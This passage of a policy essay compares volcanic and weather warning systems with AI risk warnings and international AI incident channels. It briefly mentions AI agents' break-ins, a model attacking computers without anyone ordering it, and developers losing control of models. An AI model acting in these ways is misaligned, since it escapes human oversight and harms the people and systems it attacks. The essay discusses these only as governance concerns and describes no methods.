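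A report to a regulator does not warn anyone else. Gomez and Machado, in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response*, propose eight criteria for deciding when governments should alert each other. Officials first check that AI helped cause the incident and that it falls within the rules' scope, which excludes military uses. If it involves help with weapons of mass destruction, theft of a model's weights, or a developer losing control, they alert other governments at once, before anyone has confirmed harm. For any other incident, they consider whether it is part of a pattern, how severe the harm is, whether containing it requires other countries' help, and whether irreversible harm extends across borders. Near misses that reveal a danger to others also justify an alert.

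Armero had no triggers for immediate action. Gomez and Machado argue that waiting for confirmed harm is especially dangerous when the person who first sees the problem can't see its consequences. For example, a developer may know that thieves have copied its model but be unable to find out what they are doing with it. Gomez and Machado also criticise European and Californian rules for relying too much on confirmed harm and on single incidents, since some harms appear only as a pattern across many incidents.

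Their criteria would probably have classed the Hugging Face break-in as at least a near miss. It might also have counted as a developer losing control, which would have called for immediate escalation, but there is no agreed definition of loss of control. Gomez and Machado name it as one of the areas where definitions are weakest. If a trigger contains an undefined term, officials have to argue during an incident about whether it has been met, which the rule was meant to prevent.

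### The channel between the United States and China

In September 2026 the American and Chinese presidents, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue on AI. *Urgent* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, confirmed both. Before the summit, the United States had proposed an alert system for incidents that threaten national security (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

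The channel would let one government quickly warn the other that, for example, a model from its own country was attacking the other's computers without anyone having ordered it to. That could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding and speed up the response. But Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other. On 10 November, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described the channel as a direct way to report serious incidents, according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

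The two governments may have settled these details privately. If they have not, the channel resembles the radio link between Ibagué and Armero, which let officials send a message but came with no rules for when to send one or what the recipients should do with it. Each side also has reasons to hesitate, since an alert could reveal how its models work or embarrass one of its companies. A list of incidents that always require a call would make hesitating harder, and the immediate triggers that Gomez and Machado propose would be a good start. A monthly test call would also help, since it would take little effort and show whether anyone answers.

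### Waiting for a warning shot

Mengesha writes that many researchers expect governments to accept strict and costly AI rules only after a harmful incident or near miss, often called a warning shot. Some people concerned about AI hope for one. Volcanic history gives some support to the expectation that governments act after such events. Colombian agencies became much more active after the harmless explosion of September 1985, volcanologists made their film after Armero, and Japan tightened its criteria after Ontake.

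People also forget warning shots or draw the wrong lesson from them. A lahar devastated the site of Armero in 1845, yet by 1985 a town had grown up there. The ash that fell on the afternoon of 13 November made an eruption of Ruiz seem like a nuisance. A minor AI incident could make AI failures seem like a nuisance too, if nobody is hurt and the company fixes the problem within a week.

Opponents of the warning-shot view argue that it relies on the wrong comparisons. Most disasters leave politicians alive to respond, but an AI catastrophe could kill everyone, with no smaller disaster first. These opponents expect politicians who understand this to treat AI like the threat of war, and point out that governments recognised the power of nuclear weapons before anyone had exploded one. On this view, the public needs to understand the danger, but can do so without anyone dying.

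The argument is right that nobody can count on a smaller disaster coming first, but its reliance on self-interest is harder to accept. The mayor of Armero was in as much danger as anyone, but that did not help him because he misunderstood what was coming. The nuclear example is also less reassuring than it seems, since the governments that foresaw the bomb responded by racing to build it.

What governments have done about AI so far is better evidence. Republic World's *Trump–Xi Summit Puts AI Rivalry in Spotlight Amid Mythos Model Shockwaves* reports that White House officials said in May 2026 that models like Anthropic's Mythos made a communication channel with China essential. The two countries agreed on one four months later, without an AI catastrophe, so governments can act before people die. But a communication channel costs little, and Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and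 technology director, insisted that the dialogue must not drift towards global governance. Similarly, Colombia's government bought radios and printed leaflets before the eruption but refused to pay for an evacuation.

Governments may take cheap precautions in advance and expensive ones only after a disaster. If so, people who warn about AI have good reason to ask now for cheap precautions that officials can't put in place in the hours after an alert, such as agreed triggers, shutdown powers and regular drills. These would be useful whether or not a warning shot comes.

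## Whether false alarms destroy credibility

If Armero had evacuated every time Ruiz threw out ash, its people would have left unnecessarily at least once before the night a mudflow destroyed the town. Officials often fear that people will ignore the next warning after a false alarm, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect. The effect has two parts. False alarms make people trust warnings less, and people who trust warnings less do not act on them.

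Volcanic alarms are too rare for a good test, so most of the evidence comes from weather warnings. Researchers usually use the false alarm ratio, the share of warnings not followed by a disaster. The ratio is about 75% for American tornado warnings and 76% for Japan's volcanic warnings.

### Two hurricanes that turned away

In July and September 1996, Hurricanes Bertha and Fran seemed to be heading for South Carolina. The governor ordered almost the same coastal evacuation each time, but both storms came ashore in North Carolina. Dow and Cutter (1998), in *Crying Wolf: Repeat Response to Hurricane Evacuation Warnings*, tested whether the first false alarm had weakened the response to the second order. Less than two weeks after Fran, their team interviewed 271 residents of Hilton Head and Myrtle Beach at the entrances of large shops.

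About 42% of those interviewed had left for Hurricane Bertha and 60% for Hurricane Fran, and 76% had made the same choice both times. Asked about the next hurricane, a third said they would leave, 48% that it would depend on things like the storm's strength and path, and 21% that they would stay. Only a few of those who planned to stay blamed the false alarms. Most thought their homes were safe, and 81% of them had stayed through both storms.

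Fran was the stronger storm, so more people would probably have left for it anyway, and the rise could hide a small cry-wolf effect. One false alarm is also a weak test of that effect. The survey results were worse for trust in officials than for evacuation. Only 6 to 8% of residents named the governor's office as their most reliable source, compared with 15 to 18% for the Weather Channel. Dow and Cutter conclude that officials had lost credibility, but they had no survey from before Bertha, so trust in officials may already have been low.

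### Tornado warnings and deaths

In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) analysed more than 20,000 American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 and found that, other things being equal, tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of warnings had been false. A one-standard-deviation increase in the false alarm ratio, roughly a typical difference between areas, was associated with 12 to 29% more deaths and 14 to 32% more injuries.

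They also found that false alarms led to about as many deaths as longer notice prevented. If so, simply issuing more or fewer warnings would not reduce deaths. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* (2017) reported that forecasters had since raised their threshold for a warning, and so were missing more tornadoes. Simmons told the newspaper that having fewer false alarms had merit, though by his earlier calculation the change should have left the number of deaths about the same.

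Simmons and Sutter inferred from the casualties that people had ignored warnings, but areas with many false alarms may differ in other ways that a statistical model misses. Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, therefore telephoned 804 people soon after 17 severe-weather events between 2008 and 2010, asked what they had done, and compared the answers with each county's false alarm ratio over three years.

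People in counties with more false alarms were less likely to take any protective action, and in particular less likely to shelter. If 80% of people act on a warning in one county, an estimated 73% would do so in a similar county where the false alarm ratio is 20 percentage points higher. But people seemed not to notice the false alarms. On a scale from 1 (never) to 10 (all the time), 65% rated their frequency at 1 or 2, although more than half of the warnings in most of these areas were false.

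It is hard to see how people could react to something they had not noticed. They may have had a vague sense that little usually happens after a warning, without counting those warnings as false. Or something else about the counties with many false alarms may have made people slower to act. The researchers urge caution, and only 11% of the households they tried to reach took part.

### Why the field studies disagree

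Two other surveys got different results. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed the south-eastern United States, where most American tornado deaths occur. Watanabe, Kotani and colleagues (2026), in *Emotional responses and perceptions of false alarms in flood warnings*, questioned 997 residents of Kyushu, a flood-prone region of Japan. The table compares their findings with those of Trainor and colleagues.

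| Study | Where more warnings had really been false, people acted | People who thought more warnings had been false acted |
|---|---|---|
| Trainor and colleagues, tornadoes | Less | About the same |
| Lim and colleagues, tornadoes | About the same | More |
| Watanabe and colleagues, floods | Not reported | Less |

None of the three teams found a clear link between the number of false warnings and the number people thought were false. The surveys may therefore be measuring different things under the same name. People who pay close attention to warnings might notice more false alarms and also take shelter more often, which would explain the odd result in the south-eastern states. People who have already decided to stay at home might also remember more false alarms to justify their decision.

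Kotani, Ogawa and Matsushima (2025), in *Does the Performance of a Flood Early Warning System Affect Casualties*, studied the 2018 floods in western Japan, which killed or injured more than 700 people. They found more deaths, injuries and property damage where the false alarm ratio was higher, but no such pattern for missed events. Their sample included 127 towns and cities, but they had a false alarm ratio only for each of four prefectures and assumed that it applied to every town there. This amounts to comparing four places, which could differ for many reasons. They also calculated the ratio from the same flood and assumed that earlier warnings had been about as accurate.

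The kind of hazard probably matters as well. A hurricane takes days to arrive, so people can follow its track and decide for themselves, as they did in South Carolina. A tornado warning gives people only minutes, so they have to rely mostly on their opinion of the warning. A volcanic crisis can be like either one. Residents had weeks to decide at Pinatubo and less than two hours at Armero.

Frequent warnings can also change how people interpret the absence of a warning. Kotani and colleagues describe an experiment by Oikawa and Katada that compared officials who issued evacuation advisories freely with officials who avoided false alarms. Frequent advisories got more people to leave at first, but the advantage faded, and people began to take it as a reason to stay when no advisory came.

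### What experiments add

In an experiment, researchers can change only the number of false alarms. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, had several hundred students play the manager of a road crew for 60 winter nights. Each night they chose between paying $1,000 to salt the roads and risking a $5,000 penalty if the roads froze. By the cost-loss rule, they should have salted whenever the chance of freezing was at least 20%.

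A computer advised the students when to salt. For some it recommended salt at a 10% chance of freezing, for others at 20, 30 or 40%. Between 53 and 68% of its recommendations were false alarms, with the most at the 10% setting. Students trusted the advice more when it produced fewer false alarms, but only slightly, from 2.3 to 2.8 on a six-point scale. They made their worst decisions with the 10% setting, and followed the advice less at 10% and 40% than at the settings in between. Moving from 20% to 30%, the kind of change a cautious forecaster might make to protect credibility, made no significant difference.

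Telling the students the probability of freezing helped more. Those who saw it alongside the advice followed the advice more often and made better decisions. A recommendation to salt the roads looks wrong if the night stays mild, but a forecast of a 30% chance of freezing does not.

Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel (2023), in *False and missed alarms in seasonal forecasts affect individual adaptation choices*, found something similar with members of the British public. Participants went through ten imaginary seasons and said how much they would pay for protection against extreme weather. The researchers randomly gave some of them forecasts that produced a false alarm in nearly half of the first nine seasons. These people were later willing to pay less for protection after a warning. People who had experienced missed events were willing to pay more, whether or not they received a warning.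 But past errors affected people's choices much less than the probability in the forecast did.

Early mistakes may do lasting damage to trust. Hembach-Stunden and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which participants who began with a very inaccurate forecast never fully regained trust in the forecasts, even after they improved. All these games had stakes of a few dollars at most, so they are better evidence of how people learn from errors than of how many would evacuate.

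### Whether it still pays to warn early

These results allow a rough test of the trade-off between false alarms and missed events. Suppose again that an observatory can use a loose rule that catches 18 of 20 eruptions with a false alarm ratio of 69%, or a strict rule that catches 12 with a ratio of 45%.

If 80% of people respond to warnings under the strict rule, the estimate from Trainor and colleagues implies that about 71% would respond under the loose one. The loose rule would still protect more people, because 71% of those threatened by 18 eruptions outnumber 80% of those threatened by 12. Response under the loose rule would have to fall to about 53% before the strict rule protected as many people.

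This calculation uses a figure from tornado warnings, which usually ask people to go indoors for less than an hour. A false alarm that leads to months of evacuation could reduce trust much more. There have been too few volcanic false alarms to measure the effect, but three cases suggest what it depends on.

### Long Valley, 1982

Long Valley is a large volcanic depression in eastern California, with the ski town of Mammoth Lakes at its edge. In May 1980 four earthquakes of about magnitude 6 struck the area, and surveyors then found that the middle of the valley had risen by about 25 cm. In May 1982 the USGS issued a "notice of potential volcanic hazard", the mildest of its three kinds of statement. The agency did not forecast an eruption or ask anyone to leave.

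The *Los Angeles Times* published the news before the USGS had briefed local officials. House prices fell, some businesses closed, and many residents blamed the USGS. A national recession and earlier overbuilding caused part of the slump. In 1990, the economists Bernknopf, Brookshire and Thayer found that the official notices had hurt investment in the area but had not reduced the number of visitors.

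In January 1983 another swarm of earthquakes struck, and scientists thought that magma had risen to within a few kilometres of the surface. The county built a second road out of town. Local people objected to calling it an escape route, and it became the Mammoth Scenic Loop.

In 1983 the USGS also replaced its three kinds of statement with a single formal warning, for dangers that needed a prompt response. The change ended the Long Valley notice but left the agency without an official way to describe milder unrest. In 1991 USGS scientists wrote a plan for Long Valley with graded levels, each tied to a response, and in 1997 they switched to a four-colour code. Strong unrest returned later that year, but the colour stayed green and there was no comparable uproar.

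The 1982 notice accurately reported unrest in the valley. But residents learned of it from a newspaper, could not see the swelling that had prompted it, and received no compensation when their houses lost value. Those circumstances caused their anger at least as much as the lack of an eruption did.

### Pozzuoli, 1983–84

Pozzuoli is a port west of Naples, in the middle of the Campi Flegrei volcanic basin. The ground there rises and sinks over decades. In 1970, when it was rising, the authorities sent soldiers to clear about 3,000 people from the old quarter at short notice. No eruption followed, and many residents suspected that officials had wanted the land.

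The ground rose again between 1982 and 1984, this time by about 1.8 metres. Thousands of earthquakes damaged buildings, and the harbour became too shallow for some boats. From October 1983 the authorities moved about 40,000 people out of the town centre, partly because the buildings were unsafe and partly because scientists could not rule out an eruption. The uplift stopped at the end of 1984 without an eruption.

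The state built a new district, Monteruscello, a few kilometres away, and many families never moved back. They lost their neighbourhood and often their livelihood. The evacuation was unnecessary as protection from an eruption, but it took people out of cracked buildings during an earthquake swarm, so whether it counts as a false alarm depends on its purpose.

In 2006, two decades after the evacuation, Ricci and colleagues surveyed 1,161 people living in the basin. Most still thought an eruption was likely and would be serious, although they worried more about earthquakes and ground movement. Their belief in the danger does not show that they trusted the people who would announce it.

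The ground at Campi Flegrei, near Naples, began to rise again in 2005, and by mid-2025 it had risen about 1.4 metres. Officials raised the alert from green to yellow, the second of four levels, in December 2012 and kept it there for more than a decade. Several earthquakes above magnitude 4 struck in 2024 and 2025, and the authorities moved hundreds of families out of damaged homes without declaring that an eruption was near. Keeping the alert at yellow avoids a false alarm on the scale of the 1983 evacuation of Pozzuoli, but people who have lived with yellow for years may stop noticing it.

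### Santorini, 2025

In late January 2025, earthquakes began under the seabed north-east of Santorini, a Greek island built by a volcano that last erupted in 1950. Thousands followed over the next few weeks, the largest about magnitude 5.3. Officials closed schools, told people to avoid certain harbours and steep slopes, and declared a state of emergency on 6 February that lasted until early March. More than 11,000 people left, although officials did not order an evacuation.

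At first the official scientific committees said the earthquakes came from ordinary faults, not the volcano. Later research, including a paper in *Nature* that September, concluded that a large sheet of magma had pushed sideways through the crust and stopped a few kilometres below the seabed. The people who left had therefore been closer to an eruption than the authorities had told them.

The crisis came in winter, when few tourists visit, and the government paid an allowance to workers whose employers suspended their contracts. Hotels still suffered, because fewer visitors flew in that summer than the year before. No survey seems to have measured residents' trust before and after the crisis. Most residents came back within weeks, and there was no public campaign against the scientists like the one in Mammoth Lakes.

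### What makes a false alarm forgivable

False alarms seem to damage credibility less when people can see or feel the reason for the warning. Santorini's residents felt the shaking, and Pozzuoli's could watch their harbour rise. In Carnation, Washington, a dam-failure siren went off by mistake eight times in four years. One resident told Nautilus that she no longer trusted it and would now wait to find out whether an alarm was real. Another drove to the evacuation site each time. Faulty equipment caused those alarms, so residents could learn from them only that the siren was unreliable.

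Explaining a false alarm afterwards probably helps too. Trainor and colleagues asked people what a false alarm was. About 41% described a reasonable warning of something that then did not happen, while 35% described a warning that should not have been given, including a few who accused forecasters of lying. In the United States nobody routinely tells the public that a tornado warning was false or why, so people decide for themselves which kind it was. There is little evidence that this affects what they do, because in the same survey people's definitions did not predict whether they took shelter.

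Who pays may matter most when the alarm lasts a long time. The state rehoused people from Pozzuoli and supported workers on Santorini, but homeowners in Mammoth Lakes bore their own losses. On Guadeloupe in 1976 everyone could see the steam explosions, but the evacuees bore much of the cost and the scientists never agreed on an explanation. These four cases differ in too many ways to show which factor affected trust. Compensation is fair even if it does nothing for trust, and an explanation costs almost nothing.

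People's feelings about a false alarm also seem to affect what they do next. In Kyushu, Watanabe and colleagues found that people who thought false alarms were common were less likely to evacuate, but the effect was weaker among those who felt pleased or relieved when nothing happened. The researchers suggest that officials present a false alarm as an evacuation drill. This is reasonable after one night in a school hall, but much less so after four months away from home.

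### Which AI warnings were false alarms

Critics often say that people who warn about AI have cried wolf. The *New York Times* journalist Kevin Roose argued in late 2024 that the public was starting to discount such warnings because companies kept releasing new systems and no catastrophe followed. This criticism does not distinguish between predicted harms that failed to happen, those that have not happened yet, and those that someone prevented.

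Among AI warnings, OpenAI's about GPT-2 comes closest to a false alarm. In February 2019 the company announced this text-writing model but withheld the full version, fearing that people would use it for spam, impersonation and fake news. It released larger versions in stages and the complete model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Journalists had described GPT-2 as too dangerous to release, and people still cite it as proof that AI companies exaggerate.

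OpenAI had been more careful than the headlines suggested. It called the decision an experiment and admitted it might be wrong. It also had a way to end the alarm, which it did within nine months, and the delay did the public little harm. People later used much stronger models for spam and impersonation, so OpenAI had warned of a real kind of misuse too early. At Mount Agung in 2017, the authorities lowered the alert three weeks before the eruption. In both cases, anyone who judged the alarm on the day it ended would have underestimated the danger.

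The open letter of March 2023, eventually signed by more than 30,000 people, asked laboratories to pause the training of models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. No laboratory did, and no catastrophe followed. But the letter did not predict one by any date, and neither did the one-sentence statement on extinction that May. Critics wrongly treat a request for precautions as a forecast that disaster will follow without them.

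A warning without a date has its own weakness, because nothing can ever count against it. How much a few quiet years should reassure people depends on what the warner believed. Suppose someone in mid-2023 thought there was a 10% chance of catastrophe by 2100, spread evenly over the period. After three and a half quiet years, the estimate should fall only to about 9.6%. Someone who thought there was a 50% chance within five years should now put the chance for the remaining year and a half at about 23%. A few quiet years are good evidence against forecasts of disaster soon, but almost no evidence against forecasts that it could happen within a lifetime. If warners give a time range, others can tell which kind of forecast they are making.

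Some proposals set the threshold for alarm too low. In 2023 The Future Society, an AI policy non-profit, suggested strict controls on models trained with as few as 10²³ calculations. Meta had probably already passed that figure with a model that anyone could download, and nothing terrible happened. This was a proposed rule, not a prediction, but people who remember it have some reason to doubt the next threshold. Mengesha similarly argues in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that false positives erode credibility and create pressure to relax standards.

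A warning is hardest to prove right when people act on it and prevent the harm. Before 2000, programmers spent years repairing software that stored only the last two digits of the year. Little went wrong on 1 January, and many people concluded that the danger had been imaginary. The repairs fixed real faults, but countries that had done much less, such as Italy, also had few serious failures, so some of the spending was probably unnecessary.

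AI developers can test whether an alarm was false instead of arguing about it afterwards. If a company adds safeguards because a model might help someone make a weapon, it can have testers seek that help from a copy without the safeguards and publish how far they got. It can also count the dangerous requests that its filters blocked. If the unprotected copy gives little help, the company can say that the alarm was false and relax the safeguards. If the copy helps a lot, the company has evidence that the absence of an attack was not just luck.

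### Whether the public has stopped listening

Surveys do not show the public losing interest in AI risk as warnings have accumulated. The Pew Research Center found that 37% of American adults were more concerned than excited about AI in 2021, 52% in 2023 and 50% in 2025. Concern rose over the period that included the 2023 statements, then stayed level. People worry about jobs and misinformation as well as catastrophe, so these figures are weak evidence of how they judge the most extreme warnings.

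Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested those warnings more directly, in three experiments with 10,800 participants. People who read headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk became more concerned about catastrophe and no less concerned about present harms. The experiments did not measure the effect of repeated warnings when nothing happens. Nobody appears to have run the AI equivalent of the road-salt experiment, in which people receive a series of warnings, see how each turns out, and then decide whether to act on the next. Such an experiment would be inexpensive and could test whether stating a probability protects trust in AI warnings as it does in forecasts of ice.

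The weather studies give AI developers one reason for concern. Some people in Trainor and colleagues' survey suspected dishonesty behind a false alarm, even though tornado forecasters gain nothing from frightening people. AI companies sell the products they warn about, so the public can easily see a false alarm as advertising.

President Trump made an accusation of that kind on 14 September 2026, when he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax" (Associated Press, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*, 2026). A hoax is a deliberate deception, which is a more serious charge than a mistaken forecast. He then set up a government task force on AI. Less than eight weeks after the "hoax" remark, he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, 2026).

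This is not good evidence that the warnings won back his trust. The break-ins by AI agents that summer had already happened when he used the word "hoax", and he may have changed his position for diplomatic or electoral reasons. Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026) reports that on 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation". Evidently, a leader who has publicly dismissed a warning can still accept some precautions within weeks, at least while they demand little.

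## Who speaks, who decides and who is held responsible

In 1976 officials on Guadeloupe had to choose between scientists who contradicted each other in public. The dispute started a debate in the journals about how volcanologists should behave in a crisis, and in 1999 their international association issued guidelines. These cover who should speak and who should decide, but hardly touch on who should be held responsible for a mistake, and courts in Italy and New Zealand have since had to decide that question.

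### The 1999 guidelines

*Professional conduct of scientists during volcanic crises* (Newhall, Aramaki and colleagues, 1999) bases its advice on problems from past crises. Chris Newhall and Raymundo Punongbayan, who both contributed to it, had helped to run the warnings at Pinatubo. Its guiding principle is that a volcanologist's highest duty in a crisis is to public safety, ahead of research or reputation. Nobody can enforce this, since the international volcanology association (IAVCEI) calls itself neither policeman nor judge.

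They ask every observatory to write a crisis plan while its volcanoes are quiet. The plan should assign each task, including leading the team, and set rules for sharing data and settling disagreements. They also advise observatories to choose leaders for their ability to lead, because too many have simply promoted a good scientist.

The team should then give the public a single agreed message. Each member estimates the probability of every possible outcome, the team combines the estimates, and everyone agrees to support the result. Someone drafts the forecast before anyone announces it, partly because drafting shows whether the team agrees.

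If serious differences remain, a neutral leader or spokesperson should publicly explain them and what the team is doing to resolve them. A visiting scientist who still disagrees should ask the local team to acknowledge the opposing view and let the visitor explain it at the same time. If the team refuses, the visitor has to judge whether speaking out would do more good than harm.

The guidelines also say that if volcanologists take an unlikely disaster seriously enough to watch for its warning signs, or to take precautions themselves, they should tell officials about it. They should never deliberately overstate or understate a danger.

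Newhall (2017), in *Cultural Differences and the Importance of Trust Between Volcanologists and Partners*, explains that when scientists publicly give competing advice, officials have to decide whom to believe, and they may go by personality as much as by evidence. If the quarrel continues, officials lose faith in all the scientists. Trust can recover, as it partly did around Tungurahua in Ecuador, where volcanologists lost it by overestimating the hazard early on and regained some of it by recruiting residents as observers.

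The one-voice rule is weak because it relies on the person who speaks. At Pinatubo, Punongbayan was the spokesman, and he left uncertainties out of his public statements. The protection the guidelines give a dissenter also depends on the leader being fair.

### Whether scientists should set the alert level

Under the guidelines, officials may ask scientists for forecasts alone or also for suggestions about what to do. But Newhall and colleagues tell scientists to be wary if officials want them to choose and order the protective measures, because the scientists may be taking on the officials' legal and political liability.

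Paolo Papale, of Italy's national institute of geophysics and volcanology, thinks that scientists who raise a volcano's alert level are making a decision for society without a mandate to do so. Volcanoes don't change in four or five neat steps, so an alert level is useful only because people act on it. Papale wants scientists to publish probabilities and officials to choose the thresholds for action. Officials could still use alert levels, but they would define them and decide when to change them. He accepts levels set by scientists where speed matters most, as in warnings to airlines, or where precautions cost little.

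For her doctoral thesis, *Standardising the USGS volcano alert level system* (2011), Carina Fearnley studied how scientists set alert levels at the US Geological Survey's five observatories. She found that social and environmental risks played a key part in changing a level. Fearnley and Beaven later drew on the same research, which included 93 interviews with scientists and the people who used their warnings. The scientists thought of the level as a short description of the volcano, while users took it as a sign of how urgently they needed to respond.

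Fearnley and Beaven argue that no rule can keep scientists to pure science once they are advising people with decisions to make. They want scientists and officials to discuss the alert levels openly together, with the reasons visible to everyone. They agree with Papale that scientists should not make the non-scientific decisions, so the remaining dispute is whether the scientific judgement can be kept separate from its consequences.

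Scientists who give probabilities would still face the pressure that worries Papale. Suppose officials have announced that they will evacuate a town at 10%, and the evidence supports anything from 8 to 12%. A scientist choosing between 9% and 11% would know that the choice determines whether the town is evacuated. But if the scientist states a number, an inquiry can later check it against the evidence and see who set the threshold.

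Fearnley's evidence shows that social factors influence the alert levels, but not that this influence is desirable. The interviews date from 2007 to 2009 and cover only one country. They did not test whether joint discussion produces earlier or more accurate warnings.

The two proposals are more compatible than the dispute suggests. Scientists and officials could agree on thresholds and wording during quiet years, when Fearnley and Beaven most want them to talk. During a crisis, the scientists could then estimate the probability on their own, and officials would be responsible for deciding how to respond.

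An alert level can also reflect how little scientists know. After the 2019 eruption at Whakaari, an island volcano in New Zealand, the monitoring service GeoNet lowered the level to 2 but explained that the level partly reflected uncertainty, because it had no working sensors on the island. Readers could not tell from the number alone how much of the warning was due to the volcano's activity and how much to the lack of working sensors.

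### L'Aquila, 2009

The best-known trial of scientists over a warning concerned an earthquake. By March 2009, small earthquakes had been shaking L'Aquila, in central Italy, for months. A local laboratory technician, Giampaolo Giuliani, was predicting a larger one from measurements of radon gas, and people were frightened. After a magnitude 4.1 shock on 30 March, the Civil Protection Department called its advisory commission on major risks to a meeting in the city the next day.

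Seismologists have no reliable way to predict earthquakes, and the experts at the meeting were right to reject Giuliani's method. They also said that a large earthquake was unlikely but that nobody could rule one out. The public heard a different message from Bernardo De Bernardinis, the department's deputy head, who had told a television reporter that there was no danger because the small shocks were releasing energy. Small earthquakes do not make a large one less likely in this way. De Bernardinis also agreed when the reporter suggested that people could relax with a glass of wine.

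A magnitude 6.3 earthquake struck early on 6 April and killed 309 people. Many families in the area customarily went outside after a shock. Relatives of some of the dead testified that the reassurance had persuaded their families to stay in bed that night after two smaller shocks.

The right advice depended on how strong the house was. Suppose a night in the car costs a resident the equivalent of $100 in cold and lost sleep, and the resident's life is valued at $2 million. If a large earthquake would give someone in a weak stone house a 5% chance of dying, the cost-loss threshold for sleeping outside is a 0.1% chance of such an earthquake that night. In a sound modern building, where the chance of dying might be 0.1%, the threshold is 5%. These figures are illustrative, but they show how the experts could have given useful advice without predicting whether an earthquake would happen.

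Prosecutors charged seven participants in the meeting with manslaughter. Fearnley and Beaven describe them as five scientists and two emergency managers. One of the scientists was the volcanologist Franco Barberi, who had helped to write the 1999 guidelines. In October 2012 a court convicted all seven and sentenced each to six years in prison. In November 2014 an appeal court cleared everyone except De Bernardinis and reduced his sentence to two years, suspended. Italy's highest court upheld that result a year later.

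The prosecutors argued that the defendants had assessed the risk superficially and reassured the public without good reason, though people often describe the case as a trial for failing to predict an earthquake. The courts ultimately blamed the official who had spoken to the public. The scientists contributed to the failure because nobody from the commission corrected the statement during the following six days.

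The guidelines would have helped here. They recommend answering an unfounded forecast by rebutting its main claims and, if necessary, convening a respected panel. Officials at L'Aquila did convene a panel, but "this prediction has no basis" became "there is no danger", and that false reassurance was the only official message the city heard. The commission had no spokesperson of its own, and nobody had put its conclusions into an agreed public statement.

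### Whakaari, 2019

Whakaari, also called White Island, is a volcano off New Zealand's North Island, and tour companies used to take visitors onto its crater floor. GNS Science, a government-owned research institute, monitored the volcano and set its alert level, which it raised from 1 to 2 in November 2019. On 9 December the volcano erupted while 47 tourists and guides were ashore, and a surge of ash, steam and rock swept across the crater floor. According to the trial judge in *WorkSafe New Zealand v Whakaari Management Limited* (Thomas, 2023), 22 people died and all 25 survivors were injured, most of them seriously.

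New Zealand uses Levels 0 to 2 for a volcano that is not erupting and Levels 3 to 5 for one that is. Whakaari was always restless enough for at least Level 1, so only Levels 1 and 2 were available before an eruption. Level 2 meant "moderate to heightened" unrest and did not estimate the chance of an explosion. The year before the 2019 eruption, Fearnley and Beaven had praised the scale for leaving out forecasts, which made levels quicker to set. But this left Whakaari's tour operators to work out for themselves what Level 2 meant for visitors. The Nightly's *Whakaari* reports that survivors had heard about the risks and signed waivers, but also remembered being told there was "nothing to worry about".

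WorkSafe New Zealand, the workplace safety regulator, charged 13 parties. The outcomes below come mainly from the summary that WorkSafe New Zealand has published.

| Who | Role | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Five tour companies | Took visitors to the island by boat or aircraft | Pleaded guilty |
| Whakaari Management | Sold the companies access to the island | Convicted in 2023; the High Court quashed the conviction in 2025 |
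| Its three directors | Ran that company | Judge dismissed the charges in 2023 |
| GNS Science | Monitored the volcano | Judge dismissed the main charge in 2022; pleaded guilty to a lesser one |
| National Emergency Management Agency | Advised the public on emergencies | Judge dismissed the charge in 2022 |
| Two travel businesses | Arranged tours | Judge dismissed the charges in 2023 |

In the emergency agency's case, WorkSafe argued that an organisation's duty to protect "other persons" covered people who might rely on its advice. Judge Thomas disagreed because the agency did no work on the island and had put nobody there. According to the NZ Herald, he thought the wider reading would go far beyond what Parliament intended. WorkSafe then offered no evidence on the similar charge against GNS (District Court, 2022), so New Zealand's scientists never stood trial over the quality of their public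 warning.

A court did fine GNS NZ$54,000 for a different failure. Before its own staff visited Whakaari, GNS assessed the risk and, if necessary, marked parts of the island that they should not enter. Thomas (2024) found in *WorkSafe New Zealand v Institute of Geological Nuclear Sciences Limited* that these assessments went "far beyond" the information in the public alert levels and bulletins. GNS had no formal process for giving them to the helicopter pilots who flew its scientists there and had to wait on the island. It relied on informal chats before take-off and kept no records of them. The judge called the remedy straightforward and inexpensive. GNS Science's *Whakaari update* (2024) stresses that the charge was unrelated to the events of 9 December.

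So GNS had a legal duty to share its detailed assessment with a pilot it hired, but not with a tourist on the same crater floor. The 1999 guidelines set a higher standard, because they ask scientists to tell officials about any danger that they themselves take precautions against. But the tour companies had their own legal duty to assess the risk, and the judge accepted that GNS could assume the companies were assessing it for their pilots.

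Whakaari Management had an even stronger defence. The trial court fined it just over NZ$1 million and ordered it to pay victims NZ$4.8 million, according to the BBC's *Volcano owners' conviction over deadly eruption thrown out*. On appeal, the High Court overturned the conviction, holding that the company did not manage or control the place where the tours happened, according to Courts of New Zealand's summary, *Whakaari Management Ltd v WorkSafe New Zealand* (2025). RNZ reports that the court agreed the company had relied on the operators to assess the risk and on GNS for information.

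Each party could point to another it had trusted. The owner trusted the operators, and Tourism Ticker (2026) reported from the inquest in September 2026 that one operator had relied too much on GNS's alert levels when deciding to continue. GNS never meant the levels to be used to settle whether tours should go ahead. RNZ (2025) reported that a lawyer for bereaved families asked the inquest whether tours at Level 2 had ever been appropriate. The inquest was still hearing evidence on oversight and risk communication in September 2026, when a former chair of White Island Tours told it that WorkSafe should have been the first to be prosecuted.

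### Whether liability improves warnings

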